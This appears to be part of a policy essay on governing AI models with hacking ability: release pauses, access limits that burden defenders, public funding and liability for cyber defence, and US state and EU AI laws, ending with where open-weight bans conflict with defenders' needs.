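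Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay, and that he could extend it if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The law would also block models that pass certain thresholds of danger without matching safety measures (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

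A release pause may slow imitators as well as criminals. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, as US officials allege, keeping the next model private would leave Moonshot without better answers to copy, and open models might fall further behind. If Moonshot relies mostly on its own research, the pause will have little effect on the gap.

The pause binds only one company, and criminals can still use every model already on the market. It also delays the benefits for defenders outside any early access scheme. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This suggests that a short pause is commercially bearable, but it is weak evidence about a pause that lasts a year while competitors keep selling.

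### Who pays for the limits

Limits on access most directly harm defenders. OpenAI's Astra will rarely build a trial exploit for a hospital's security staff unless OpenAI has approved them. Staff without approval can get one from an open model. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used an earlier open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its defenses in a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

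A small American utility may be too obscure to get verified access to a closed model, and the two House committee chairs want Chinese open models such as Kimi kept out of sensitive infrastructure. If they succeed, the utility could be left with Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi, while criminals attacking it could still use Kimi.

Limits also concentrate power. A company that decides which hospitals count as trusted defenders has influence over their security, and a government that approves the list can favour its allies. The Indian institute IDSA has complained about unequal access to Mythos. China may add its own limits. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China proposed in October to ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and to restrict exports of tools that find flaws automatically. If the United States and China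 both kept their best security tools at home, most other countries would have to ask one of them for help.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people do with models they control. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal, and a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers. Mozilla supports open models and chose examples that favour them. None of these projects needs a model that can break into a corporate network, so a ban that covered only the most dangerous models would not affect them. But as the cost of training fell, a fixed limit would begin to cover public projects like the Swiss one.

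### Public money and liability for defence

Governments that want stronger defences have to pay for them or make somebody else pay. The clearest results come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran until August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152.

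Even poor organisations can afford to find flaws at that price, but installing the patches is a separate expense. In 2021 the United States set aside $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. Divided equally among some 90,000 local governments, that would be about $2,800 each per year, not enough to pay for a part-time technician. Britain's Government Cyber Action Plan, published in January 2026, provided more than £210 million, but that money was for the government's own services.

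Liability would shift some of the cost to the companies that sell insecure software. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026, and a maker can be liable for harm caused by a missing security update. Only individuals can claim under the directive. A resident injured by contaminated water might sue the maker of a pump controller, but the water utility could not use the directive to recover its own losses.

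Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers since September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027 they will also have to supply security updates for as long as a product is likely to be in use, normally at least five years. The update requirement would help owners of new equipment, but not those still using a controller installed in 2009.

### What the laws on AI require

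American states and the EU have meanwhile put duties on the companies that train the most powerful models:

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and protecting unreleased weights; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
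| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Test models against attack, reduce systemic risks, protect the model and the computers it runs on, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

The state laws mainly require developers to disclose their precautions, and a developer can be fined for ignoring the law. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. None of the attacks known from autumn 2026 came close to either threshold. A developer whose weights were stolen would have to report the theft as a critical incident only if someone was hurt as a result.

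The EU law goes further, because the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This works for a model on a company's servers, but with an open model the Commission could only stop the official downloads, not reach the copies people already had. In the United States, some closed models are reviewed for hacking risk under a voluntary White House framework, but The Next Web reports that it leaves out open ones. ARTEX mostly runs on open models, which therefore get less scrutiny than the closed models its operators seldom use.

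The AI Act also requires AI that helps run services such as water and electricity to be protected against poisoned data and altered inputs, which is closer to what critics of insecure systems want. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, the law imposes more requirements on a company that trains a model than on a utility that uses the model to control its pumps.

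### Where the two courses meet and where they conflict

Limiting access to a model gains time that only defenders can use. If Glasswing's members find a thousand flaws and the water utilities install none of the patches, the utilities will be worse off when open models catch up, because attackers can learn from the patches where to look. Stronger defences also depend on limits, because without some delay attackers would get each new model on the same day as the people trying to fix the flaws it can find.

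AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as advance notice. If the gap stays at four to seven months, abilities like those of the models Anthropic released in November 2026 will be freely available between March and June 2027. A government could use that as a deadline for replacing the worst equipment or taking it off the internet. It would have to start with the slowest organisations, since the fast ones will probably manage by themselves.

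The two courses conflict mainly over open models with strong hacking skills. Hendrycks and colleagues would ban the release of weights above a certain level of danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor want hospitals and small agencies to have the best tools. Verified access could reconcile the two positions only if approval were quick, cheap and open to organisations without a security department. No such scheme yet covers the thousands of small utilities that would need it, so a ban on open models today would take tools away from some defenders. Such a ban would also have to include China, whose companies make the models that the attackers prefer.

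The conflict is smaller for biological weapons. A hospital needs software that finds its own security flaws, but it rarely needs a model that can help somebody rebuild a virus, and the few laboratories that need one could apply for access. A ban on weights with that ability would do defenders little harm and could prevent a much larger loss. The United States and China would still have to agree, but both governments would lose less from a limit on biology than from one on hacking, which their own agencies use.
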